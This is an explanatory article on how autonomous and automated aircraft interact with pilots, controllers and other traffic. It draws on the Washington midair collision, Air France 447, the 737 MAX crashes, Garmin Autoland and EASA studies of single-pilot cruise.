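# How autonomous aircraft interact with pilots, remote operators, air traffic control and other aircraft

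## Aircraft, airspace and the people responsible for keeping them apart

An autonomous aircraft uses its own software to do some or all of a pilot's work, such as holding a course, avoiding other traffic or landing. The term covers aircraft ranging from airliners to drones weighing a few kilograms. Some carry a pilot, and others have only a supervisor on the ground. They share airspace with conventional aircraft, so they have to fit into a system of rules, radio conversations and warning devices developed for human pilots.

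### Who does what on an airline flight

Before a scheduled flight in the United States, a dispatcher at the airline studies the weather, picks a route, calculates the fuel and decides jointly with the captain whether the flight may leave. The dispatcher then follows the flight until it lands and can propose a diversion. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses the term "operational control" for the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. The aircraft's operator holds this authority, and air traffic control has no part in it.

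Two pilots divide the work in the cockpit. The pilot flying manages the flight path, by hand near the runway and through autopilot settings for most of the journey. The pilot monitoring checks where the aircraft is and where it is heading, and usually handles the radio. Either the captain or the first officer can take either role, and they commonly swap between flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has urged airlines to define both roles explicitly in their manuals, as AIN's *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (2015) reported. If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, the two should swap roles first.

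A series of controllers handles the flight from the ground. A tower controller clears it to take off, others guide it through the climb and cruise, and another tower controller clears it to land. Each passes the flight to the next by giving the crew a new radio frequency. The controller speaks an instruction, a pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. *Conflict Management* (2003), a paper from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), quotes the treaty definition of the job, which is to prevent collisions and to expedite an orderly flow of traffic. These two aims can conflict at a busy airport.

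### Airspace and flight rules

Pilots fly under one of two sets of rules. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot files a flight plan, follows controllers' clearances in controlled airspace, and can fly through cloud using instruments alone. Under visual flight rules, a pilot flies by looking out of the window and must stay in weather clear enough to see. Airliners nearly always fly under instrument rules, while private pilots usually fly under visual rules on clear days.

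What controllers do for each kind of flight depends on the class of airspace. ICAO defines seven classes, of which A to E are controlled and F and G are uncontrolled.

| Class | Who may fly there | Whom controllers keep apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Instrument flights only | All flights |
| B | Instrument and visual flights | All flights |
| C | Instrument and visual flights | Instrument flights from everyone; visual flights from instrument flights only |
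| D | Instrument and visual flights | Instrument flights from one another |
| E | Instrument and visual flights; visual flights need no clearance | Instrument flights from one another |
| F | Instrument and visual flights | Instrument flights from one another, as far as practicable |
| G | Instrument and visual flights | Nobody |

The United States uses every class except F. Its Class A begins at 18,000 feet, where jets cruise, and Class B surrounds the busiest airports. Lower down, in Classes E and G, a light aircraft on a visual flight may have no contact with a controller, or even a radio.

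In every class of airspace, US law requires "each person operating an aircraft" to keep watch, whenever the weather permits, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". eCFR's *Right-of-way rules* apply this to instrument and visual flights alike, so an airline crew under a controller's guidance still has to look out. AOPA's *Let's not meet in the sky* points out to private pilots that set cruising altitudes, minimum visibilities and minimum distances from cloud make this easier.

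Even so, people are not very good at spotting other aircraft. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, brought together research on the subject in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Aeroplane pilots spend on average only 30 to 35 percent of their time scanning outside. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windscreen, so peripheral vision, which responds mainly to movement, can easily miss it. In flight tests, most pilots who had no warning spotted the other aircraft only when it was within one or two nautical miles. In a 1991 model based on such tests, when two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the other does not reach 85 percent until 12 seconds before impact, when they are 0.4 nautical miles apart. The NTSB has long argued that telling pilots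 to look harder cannot overcome these limits.

### Three layers against collision

Mid-air collision is one of five kinds of accident that ICAO (2025) wants every state to address in its safety planning for 2026 to 2028. ICAO's *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005) divides protection against it into three layers: strategic conflict management (planning), separation provision (keeping aircraft apart in flight) and collision avoidance (the last resort).

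Planning happens mostly before take-off. Airspace designers lay out routes that keep streams of traffic apart, and traffic managers limit how many aircraft head for the same airport at once. People make these decisions with help from scheduling software. For small drones, automated services that compare operators' flight plans are beginning to take over part of the work.

Separation means keeping aircraft at least a set distance from each other. ICAO divides the work into four steps: detect a conflict from present positions and predicted paths, devise a solution, communicate it, and monitor whether it works. For instrument flights in controlled airspace, a human controller does this with a radar display and a radio. On visual flights, the pilot does much of it by eye. ICAO requires that everyone know in advance who the "separator" is for each hazard, though one party can temporarily hand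 the role to another. In visual separation, a common example, a pilot reports the other aircraft in sight and the controller lets that pilot take responsibility for staying clear. IFATCA warned in 2003 that system designers tend to assume a controller can take the role back at any moment. Sometimes the controller cannot, because the aircraft are already closer together than the radar display can resolve or because other traffic needs attention.

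Collision avoidance is the last resort when separation has failed. Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS II, which sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It first announces "Traffic, traffic" and then, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory such as "climb". The system detects the threat and chooses the manoeuvre, and a pilot usually carries it out. Controllers have a conflict alert on their own screens. ICAO does not count collision avoidance systems when it calculates whether a separation standard is safe enough. IFATCA agrees, because it holds that a safety net must be independent of whatever it is meant to back up. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to judge by eye how close is too close, so its designers use a numerical definition of "well clear".

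All three layers failed at Washington's Reagan National Airport on the night of 29 January 2025. A US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet, flight 5342, collided about 278 feet above the river, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

The helicopter route was poorly planned. It ran beneath the approach to runway 33 with a ceiling of 200 feet, and the charts carried no warning that helicopters on it had no guaranteed separation from airliners. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within the permitted tolerances. Homendy reported that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights in the data had exceeded the ceiling at some point on the relevant stretch of the route.

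Separation then depended on the helicopter crew seeing the jet. Visual separation removed the minimum distance that controllers would otherwise have had to keep between the two aircraft, which was 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. The helicopter's instructor, who was the pilot monitoring, twice reported the jet in sight but had probably identified the wrong lights. The crew did not hear the tower's full instruction to pass behind the jet because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking.

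TCAS, the jet's collision-avoidance system, alerted the pilots with "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before the collision. They were trained not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. The system also issues resolution advisories, which tell pilots to climb or descend, but it suppresses them below 900 feet on descent to avoid false alarms near the ground. The pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

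In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation first, ahead of the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear.

### ADS-B: broadcasting a position

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) now supplements radar and eyesight. An aircraft with ADS-B Out determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it, along with its altitude and speed, at least once a second. Radar updates only every 5 to 12 seconds, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. ADS-B In equipment lets a pilot or drone operator receive the broadcasts directly.

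ADS-B coverage is incomplete. US rules generally require ADS-B Out above 10,000 feet and around major airports, so gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly elsewhere without it. Military aircraft on sensitive missions may switch it off. The FAA bars most small drones from transmitting it, partly because it fears that so many of them would saturate the frequency. Hills block the signal at low altitude, and interference with satellite navigation can corrupt the reported position.

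Cockpit alerts based on ADS-B can still help crews a great deal. The NTSB simulated the Washington encounter with an ADS-B-based alerting system in the jet. The crew would have heard a first warning 59 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction, relative height and distance, and a second at 35 seconds. This assumes the jet could receive the helicopter's position, but the helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out that night because its transponder had the wrong settings. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever it already requires ADS-B Out.

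### Situation awareness, workload and the out-of-the-loop problem

Three ideas from human factors research recur wherever people work with automatic aircraft.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's standard definition, from 1988, has three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting where they will soon be. A controller can perceive two aircraft without correctly projecting where they will be. In Washington the tower controller knew about both aircraft and had told the helicopter crew about the jet, but he expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had said it would, an expectation that had held on many earlier nights.

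Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity the current tasks use. The Washington controller was covering two positions. He later told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" when he had about ten aircraft. He had twelve 90 seconds before the collision, and in the last two minutes he and the pilots on his frequencies exchanged 29 transmissions. As workload rises, situation awareness tends to fall, because keeping the mental picture up to date also takes mental capacity.

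Having too little to do also causes problems. People who have been monitoring automation respond more slowly and less well when they need to act, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Their mental picture of the situation goes out of date because they need it less than someone who flies or controls traffic by hand, whose every action depends on it. When the machine stops or hands back control, they have to work out what is happening before acting, and their skills may have faded from lack of use.

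The supervisor in the Washington tower is a related case, although he was overseeing people rather than automation. He had been in that role for over two hours. He saw the collision but could not later recall the traffic situation or the conflict alert. Homendy connected this with a 1989 experiment in a simulated control room, where people who had been on task for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path.

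### Automation and autonomy

The US Defense Department distinguishes autonomous systems, which can "independently develop and select among different courses of action", from automated ones, which follow prescriptive rules and may not deviate from them. AIA, the American aerospace manufacturers' association, reproduces this distinction in a paper on the subject. The European regulator applies a similar test to drones. An autonomous drone handles unforeseen events itself, whereas an automatic drone flies a route that its operator fixed beforehand, and a remote pilot has to step in when something unforeseen happens.

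The word "autonomy" is often used more loosely than this. AIA itself applies it to airliner flight-control functions that the pilot cannot switch off, but such functions can still follow fixed rules, which makes them automation by the Defense Department's definition. It is more useful to judge autonomy task by task, as AIA recommends. Navigation, communication, avoiding traffic and handling emergencies are separate tasks, and an aircraft may navigate entirely by itself but need a person to handle emergencies.

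Aircraft that people call autonomous differ greatly in how much they decide for themselves. An airliner on autopilot follows a path that its crew has entered. It is automated rather than autonomous because the two pilots on board make the decisions, even if they rarely touch the controls.

The pilot of a remotely supervised cargo aircraft works from the ground. *Airspace Integration Considerations for Increasingly Autonomous Flight and Operations*, by Kopardekar, a research director at NASA, describes how companies usually start with a safety pilot on board, go on to a remote pilot, and hope eventually to have one remote pilot oversee several aircraft.

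A pilotless air taxi would carry passengers on short city trips. The main argument for leaving out the pilot is cost, since fares might otherwise be too high for daily commuting. The aircraft's software would have to make immediate decisions with people on board.

Either staff or the drone itself may be responsible for keeping a delivery drone away from other aircraft. GAO met with one commercial drone operator whose staff watch nearby aircraft on ADS-B In and direct the drones away from them. Another company's drones detect aircraft by ADS-B or by sound and turn away on their own.

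### A person in every aircraft

All of these except the ordinary airliner are hard to fit in because the airspace system assumes that each aircraft has a person aboard who can look out, talk and improvise. The assumption appears in many parts of the law. ASTM International, a standards body, reviewed the general US operating rules and found that about 115 of more than 3,000 subparagraphs could be large barriers to an autonomous uncrewed aircraft, and some 370 more would be a hurdle, according to AIA.

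Cameras, radar and ADS-B In can replace a pilot's visual lookout. A regulator then has to decide how well they must perform, although nobody ever set such a figure for human lookout. AIA observes that aviation relies on people for many tasks without knowing how well they will perform on a given day. Research on see and avoid suggests that matching a human lookout would be a modest target.

Talking and improvising are harder to specify. Minutes before the Washington collision, the tower controller asked the pilots of flight 5342 whether they could land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, because arrivals were bunching up and he needed gaps for departures. The two pilots talked it over, agreed, and flew a low turn by eye toward a runway that took only 5 to 7 percent of arrivals from that direction. Controllers there made such requests routinely. An aircraft with nobody on board would have to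 understand the question or relay it to a remote pilot, perhaps by satellite and with a delay. Kopardekar considers reliable transcription of controllers' speech a precondition for flying without a supervising pilot. The aircraft would also have to judge whether the wind and runway length were acceptable, give an answer the controller could rely on, and fly a path no one had planned. In an emergency, it would have to do the same while the controller cleared other aircraft out of its way.

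## When a pilot on board must take over from automation

An airliner's autopilot can fly only while its sensor readings agree and the aircraft stays within certain limits. When either condition fails, the autopilot disconnects and an alarm sounds. The pilot flying must take the controls and keep the aircraft steady while the crew notices what has changed, works out why, chooses a procedure and carries it out.

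### Between the alarm and the response

Some problems set off no alarm. One is mode confusion, in which a pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Slides by SA Technologies, Mica Endsley's company, give a possible example. An Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992, perhaps because the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but commanded a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 800 feet per minute. If the crew made this mistake, the autopilot was working normally and a warning system had no fault to detect.

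A loud alarm makes a failure easy to notice but can startle the crew. Startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, can make a pilot's first control movements too large, and it interferes with thinking for a while afterwards. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank in *The unseen hand* that startle is more likely when an emergency interrupts monotony. He was talking about remote pilots, but a crew cruising at night is in much the same position.

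Pilots have more difficulty diagnosing a fault when it sets off many alerts. In a modern aircraft, several systems may use the same sensor, and each can produce its own warning when the sensor fails. Research reviewed in the NTSB's September 2019 recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, suggests that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first.

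Even a pilot with the right diagnosis needs the manual skill to act on it, which may have faded.

### Bainbridge's ironies and an experiment on being out of the loop

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of these problems, though it is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge started from the view that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

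She cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

She described how an experienced operator taking over a plant brings it to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice, and must take over when something is already wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Operators of manually controlled plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a pilot has no such time to prepare when the autopilot disconnects.

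Bainbridge suggested that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways, and that operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise in a simulator. They should also rehearse a few responses thoroughly enough that these give them time to think. She doubted that written procedures could cover everything, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

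Her paper was an argument built on earlier research. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of it in an experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and had different amounts of control over it. Then the system failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

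This supports designs in which the pilot keeps making some of the decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed up by comparing several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. But the 1995 experiment measured how quickly people made navigation decisions, not whether a startled pilot can hand-fly an airliner at 35,000 feet.

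### Air France 447: the autopilot hands back control

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs what followed almost second by second.

Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew mainly had to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings returned about a minute later at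 most.

The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and tried to correct a roll with large side-to-side movements. These kept the aircraft rocking, much as Bainbridge had predicted of someone out of practice. The pilot also raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees within ten seconds of taking over. At one point the aircraft was climbing at about 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed rapidly.

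The pilot monitoring announced "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the disconnection. He then read out messages from the central warning display, which listed consequences such as the loss of automatic thrust. No message indicated that the airspeed was unreliable, although the aircraft's computers had detected the problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to fear flying too fast. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

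The cockpit was also noisy. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the start of the main stall warning. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Lowering the nose gets an aircraft out of a stall, but the pilot flying kept pulling up. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

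BEA identified several features of the cockpit that made recovery harder:

- The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared when the speeds failed and later came back by itself. When it returned, it was set to a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The autopilot, by contrast, would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button.
- The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings on which it depended. Later in the fall, lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice the pilot responded by pulling up, and it stopped.
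- Each pilot had a separate sidestick, and neither could easily see what the other was doing with it.

BEA attributed the pilot's first abrupt pull mainly to startle, along with a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, but could not establish why he kept pulling. Possible explanations included the flight director's commands, his attention to the roll, and a fear of overspeed. The co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but at low altitude and without the many messages they faced in flight. Because they knew the exercise was coming, it could not prepare them for the surprise.

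Crews in earlier incidents of this kind had reacted in some of the same ways. Almost all those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none of the crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed in cruise. This is the best evidence that the problem went beyond two individuals. The aircraft's safety case was based on the assumption that a crew would first steady the flight path, then diagnose the fault, then find the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 failed at the first step, which prevented them from completing the other two.

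A message reading "airspeed unreliable" would probably have helped, but it might not have saved the aircraft. The crew had already said aloud that the speeds were gone and still did not connect this with the procedure. Crews in the earlier incidents had no such message either, yet they avoided any serious departure from their flight paths. The accident is a strong reason to change both the displays and the training, but we cannot tell from it how much either change would have achieved alone.

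### The 737 MAX: software that kept acting

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. It operated when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and if the reading was too high, it turned the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

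On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, a warning of an approaching stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each push. About a minute after the handover, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

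A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. They flew to their destination trimming by hand, but it had taken them more than three and a half minutes to work out what was happening.

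*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists tend to see variation in human performance as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation all depend on people's ability to adapt. The captain's experiment with the switches is a good example of such adaptation, and of why a designer cannot count on every crew to find the same solution.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. After two MCAS activations, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But they had not fully undone the nose-down trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again, which suggests someone had turned it back on. MCAS then trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing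 all 157 people on board.

The NTSB used preliminary reports on the two accidents to examine how Boeing had assessed this failure. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, correct it at once and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the shaking column and the disagreement alerts that a faulty sensor would also cause. Partly because of its assumption about pilots, Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A higher rating would have required a more detailed failure analysis, which could have exposed the design's dependence on a single sensor, whose failure later put so much strain on the pilots.

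None of the crews on the three flights responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could cause when they assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop standards for displays that make clear which problem to deal with first, and cited the confusing messages on Air France 447 as a parallel.

The Air France pilots had to take over after the automation stopped, but the 737 pilots were already flying by hand when MCAS began to act, so being out of the loop cannot be the main explanation for the 737 crashes. Better alerts would not have fixed everything that was wrong either. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) recounts that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the crash, including the reliance on a single sensor. Neither their manual nor their training had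 told the Lion Air pilots about MCAS, so they were trying to diagnose a system they did not know existed.

### When the aircraft takes over from the pilot

In an emergency automatic landing, the automation takes over from the pilot. The best-known system is Autoland, which the avionics company Garmin makes for small aircraft. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically if the pilot stops responding. The software chooses among the runways within reach based on their length, the weather, the terrain and the remaining fuel. A synthetic voice announces the emergency and the chosen airport by radio, while the cockpit screens show passengers what is happening. After landing, the system brakes the aircraft to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel Autoland at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

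Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. A workshop had installed Autoland in the 1984 aircraft in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. The two pilots were flying from Aspen without passengers, and neither was incapacitated, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025).

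Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) relayed the fullest early account, which came from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and a separate emergency mode automatically began a descent to thicker air. Autoland then engaged, and the pilots chose to leave it on. The FAA's much shorter initial statement said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency landing system "was activated", as quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

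The landing showed that the system could land an aircraft outside a test programme, but it also exposed a weakness in the automated radio calls. They reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle News, so anyone listening would have thought that nobody on board could fly. The software may be unable to distinguish an unresponsive pilot from one who has decided to let the system continue. Treating both as incapacitated is sensible because it gets the aircraft a clear runway, but controllers also need to know whether someone on board might cancel the landing and take over.

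Airbus has tested a similar idea on an A350-1000 test aircraft in its DragonFly project. The aircraft was flying to Lyon when the crew simulated sudden incapacitation over Limoges. FlightGlobal reported that the system took over and diverted to Toulouse in real air traffic. It accounted for terrain, weather and military zones when choosing where to land, and kept in contact with controllers and the airline's operations centre. It used cameras to land, which could eventually allow automatic landings at airports without the usual ground equipment.

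Isabelle Lacaze, who led the demonstration, said that the system would take over within seconds of detecting incapacitation, but she would not explain how the detection works. The method matters because the system could take control from a healthy pilot if it reacts too readily, or act only after the aircraft is already in trouble if it waits too long. Airbus presents DragonFly as help for a two-pilot crew, but the same function would be even more important with only one pilot at the controls.

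### Safety pilots and trust

Tests like these need people on board who can take back control. Lacaze, the project leader, told FlightGlobal that the test pilots and controllers were "really positive" about how feasible and acceptable the idea was. That is encouraging, but it is one person's impression. Measuring trust would mean recording when pilots expected the system to fail, when they intervened, and whether they were right.

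In tests in 2023, AI software flew the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but DARPA, the US defence research agency, said they never needed to during the dogfights.

A lack of interventions suggests that the software flew well, but it is a poor measure of trust. A safety pilot may leave the software alone because it is performing well or because the pilot has not noticed a mistake. Test pilots are also better prepared to take over than airline pilots. They know what is being tested, have planned how to respond if it goes wrong, and pay close attention throughout a short flight. An airline pilot might go years without a serious failure and then have to take over in the middle of the night.

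## Flying an airliner with one pilot at the controls

Air France 447 carried three pilots, so two could stay in the cockpit while the captain rested. Some manufacturers want to allow extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight.

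EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of solo cruising in large aircraft. EASA commissioned a study of the risks, done mostly by the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brought together the study's findings on solo cruising in June 2025.

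### What the second pilot does

One pilot can usually handle all the work during a quiet cruise. A second pilot matters most when something goes wrong, because one can watch the flight path while the other works through a checklist or talks to controllers.

The second pilot also catches mistakes. A pilot might read back a controller's heading correctly but enter a different one into the autopilot, and the other pilot has a good chance of noticing. Pilots can check their own work, but the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also keep them from seeing it.

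The third job is to take over if the other pilot becomes incapacitated. Incapacitation covers much more than sudden collapse. In a 1991 survey of airline pilots, the most common cause was stomach trouble. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. Milder cases, such as drowsiness or confusion, are clearly more common, apparently by a wide margin. Pilots surveyed for the report had noticed "subtle" incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term and many respondents counted severe fatigue, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

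Airlines train pilots to suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two remarks, or to one remark while the aircraft is well off its normal flight profile. But when researchers simulated subtle incapacitation in 1971, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, and 90 seconds on average.

US accident records suggest how much a second pilot helps when the other becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites data for 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 pilot incapacitations and 32 resulting deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely every time. However, charter aircraft of that period could not land themselves, so the difference would probably be smaller with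 modern equipment.

A second pilot does not help if the same thing disables both, as lack of oxygen did on a Helios Airways flight in 2005. Nor does it help if one pilot is locked out, as the captain was when a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed their aircraft in 2015. The co-pilot was alone in the cockpit, which would be routine if one pilot flew the cruise alone.

### What manufacturers propose instead

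In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said that an aircraft suited to solo cruising should detect incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload, help the pilot deal with failures, guard against errors and allow safe toilet breaks. The EASA study assumed that the autopilot would stay on throughout, and that the aircraft would automatically follow resolution advisories and descend if the cabin lost pressure. Some aircraft can already do both. The pilot would wake the other pilot if a serious fault or a difficult decision came up.

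Detecting an incapacitated pilot is difficult. Boeing already offers a monitor that displays "PILOT RESPONSE" when nobody has touched certain switches for a set time. But in cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for long periods, so the monitor must either wait a long time or prompt the pilot repeatedly. Cameras can measure how far a pilot's eyelids have closed, but sunglasses and changing light interfere. Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every aspect of incapacitation. Making a detector sensitive enough to react early also causes many false alarms. Data protection law may also rule out medical monitoring. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

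Manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have pilot monitoring systems, but gave no details of how these would work or how well. The researchers therefore ran the study's two experiments in existing cockpits, using their own procedures. The experiments show where a lone pilot needs help, but not whether the manufacturers' unreleased equipment would provide it.

### The Munich experiment: a sick passenger and a double failure

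*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine two-pilot crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain always took the rest break while the other pilot flew alone. The captains did not sleep but waited in a briefing room or coffee bar, and came back two or three minutes after being called. To imitate the time a sleeper needs to recover, they were supposed to only observe and be briefed until 15 minutes after the call.

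Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger on a flight to Buenos Aires fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon's airport, the obvious place to land. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated over the Atlantic, and a second failed as the captain sat down. The researchers recorded video and asked the pilots to rate their workload and situation awareness.

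The medical emergency was manageable for most of the lone pilots, whose median rating for mental demand was 3 out of 10. Four called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, which tended to keep their workload down. The other five waited until the doctor asked for an immediate landing. Three of them chose a diversion airport before the captain returned, and one of these three chose Lisbon, overlooking that it was closed. He discovered the mistake when he reviewed the decision with the captain, and they diverted to Faro instead. The mistake would have delayed them by only a few minutes, but a similar one discovered on final approach could be much more serious.

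The hydraulic failures were harder, and the median rating for mental demand rose to 7.9. Two pilots gave the maximum of 10 and two gave zero. All nine carried out the failure checklists correctly, but one accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. Three crews calculated their landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, which still worked. Their calculations ruled out every nearby runway, so they headed for London, about an hour further away, although the aircraft was displaying a message to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether the crews left out reverse thrust through caution or oversight. Both pilots were back at work by then, so the solo segment may not have been the cause.

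The workload ratings probably understate the workload of a pilot who is truly alone. Six of the nine captains in the hydraulic scenario, and five in the medical one, started helping before their 15 minutes were up. Many pilots said the fixed wait felt artificial. It also forced the pilot flying to choose between making a decision that normally belongs to the captain and losing time by waiting. One kept flying toward Iceland, and further from the alternatives in Britain, until the captain was back on duty.

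The returning captains rated their situation awareness higher than the pilots who had been flying rated theirs. They did not necessarily know more, because the questionnaire's formula subtracts the demands of the situation from the score, and someone who is only watching faces fewer demands.

Pilots also pointed out that the A350 had diagnosed the hydraulic failures for them. Several suggested that unreliable airspeed, the problem on Air France 447, could be a more critical test, though they thought that failure very unlikely on an A350.

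### The Braunschweig experiment: sleep, boredom and an engine fire

The second experiment let the resting pilot sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*) wanted ten crews to fly twice each in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who flew once each. The researchers did not pay participants, and they suspected that the politics of the subject had deterred some pilots.

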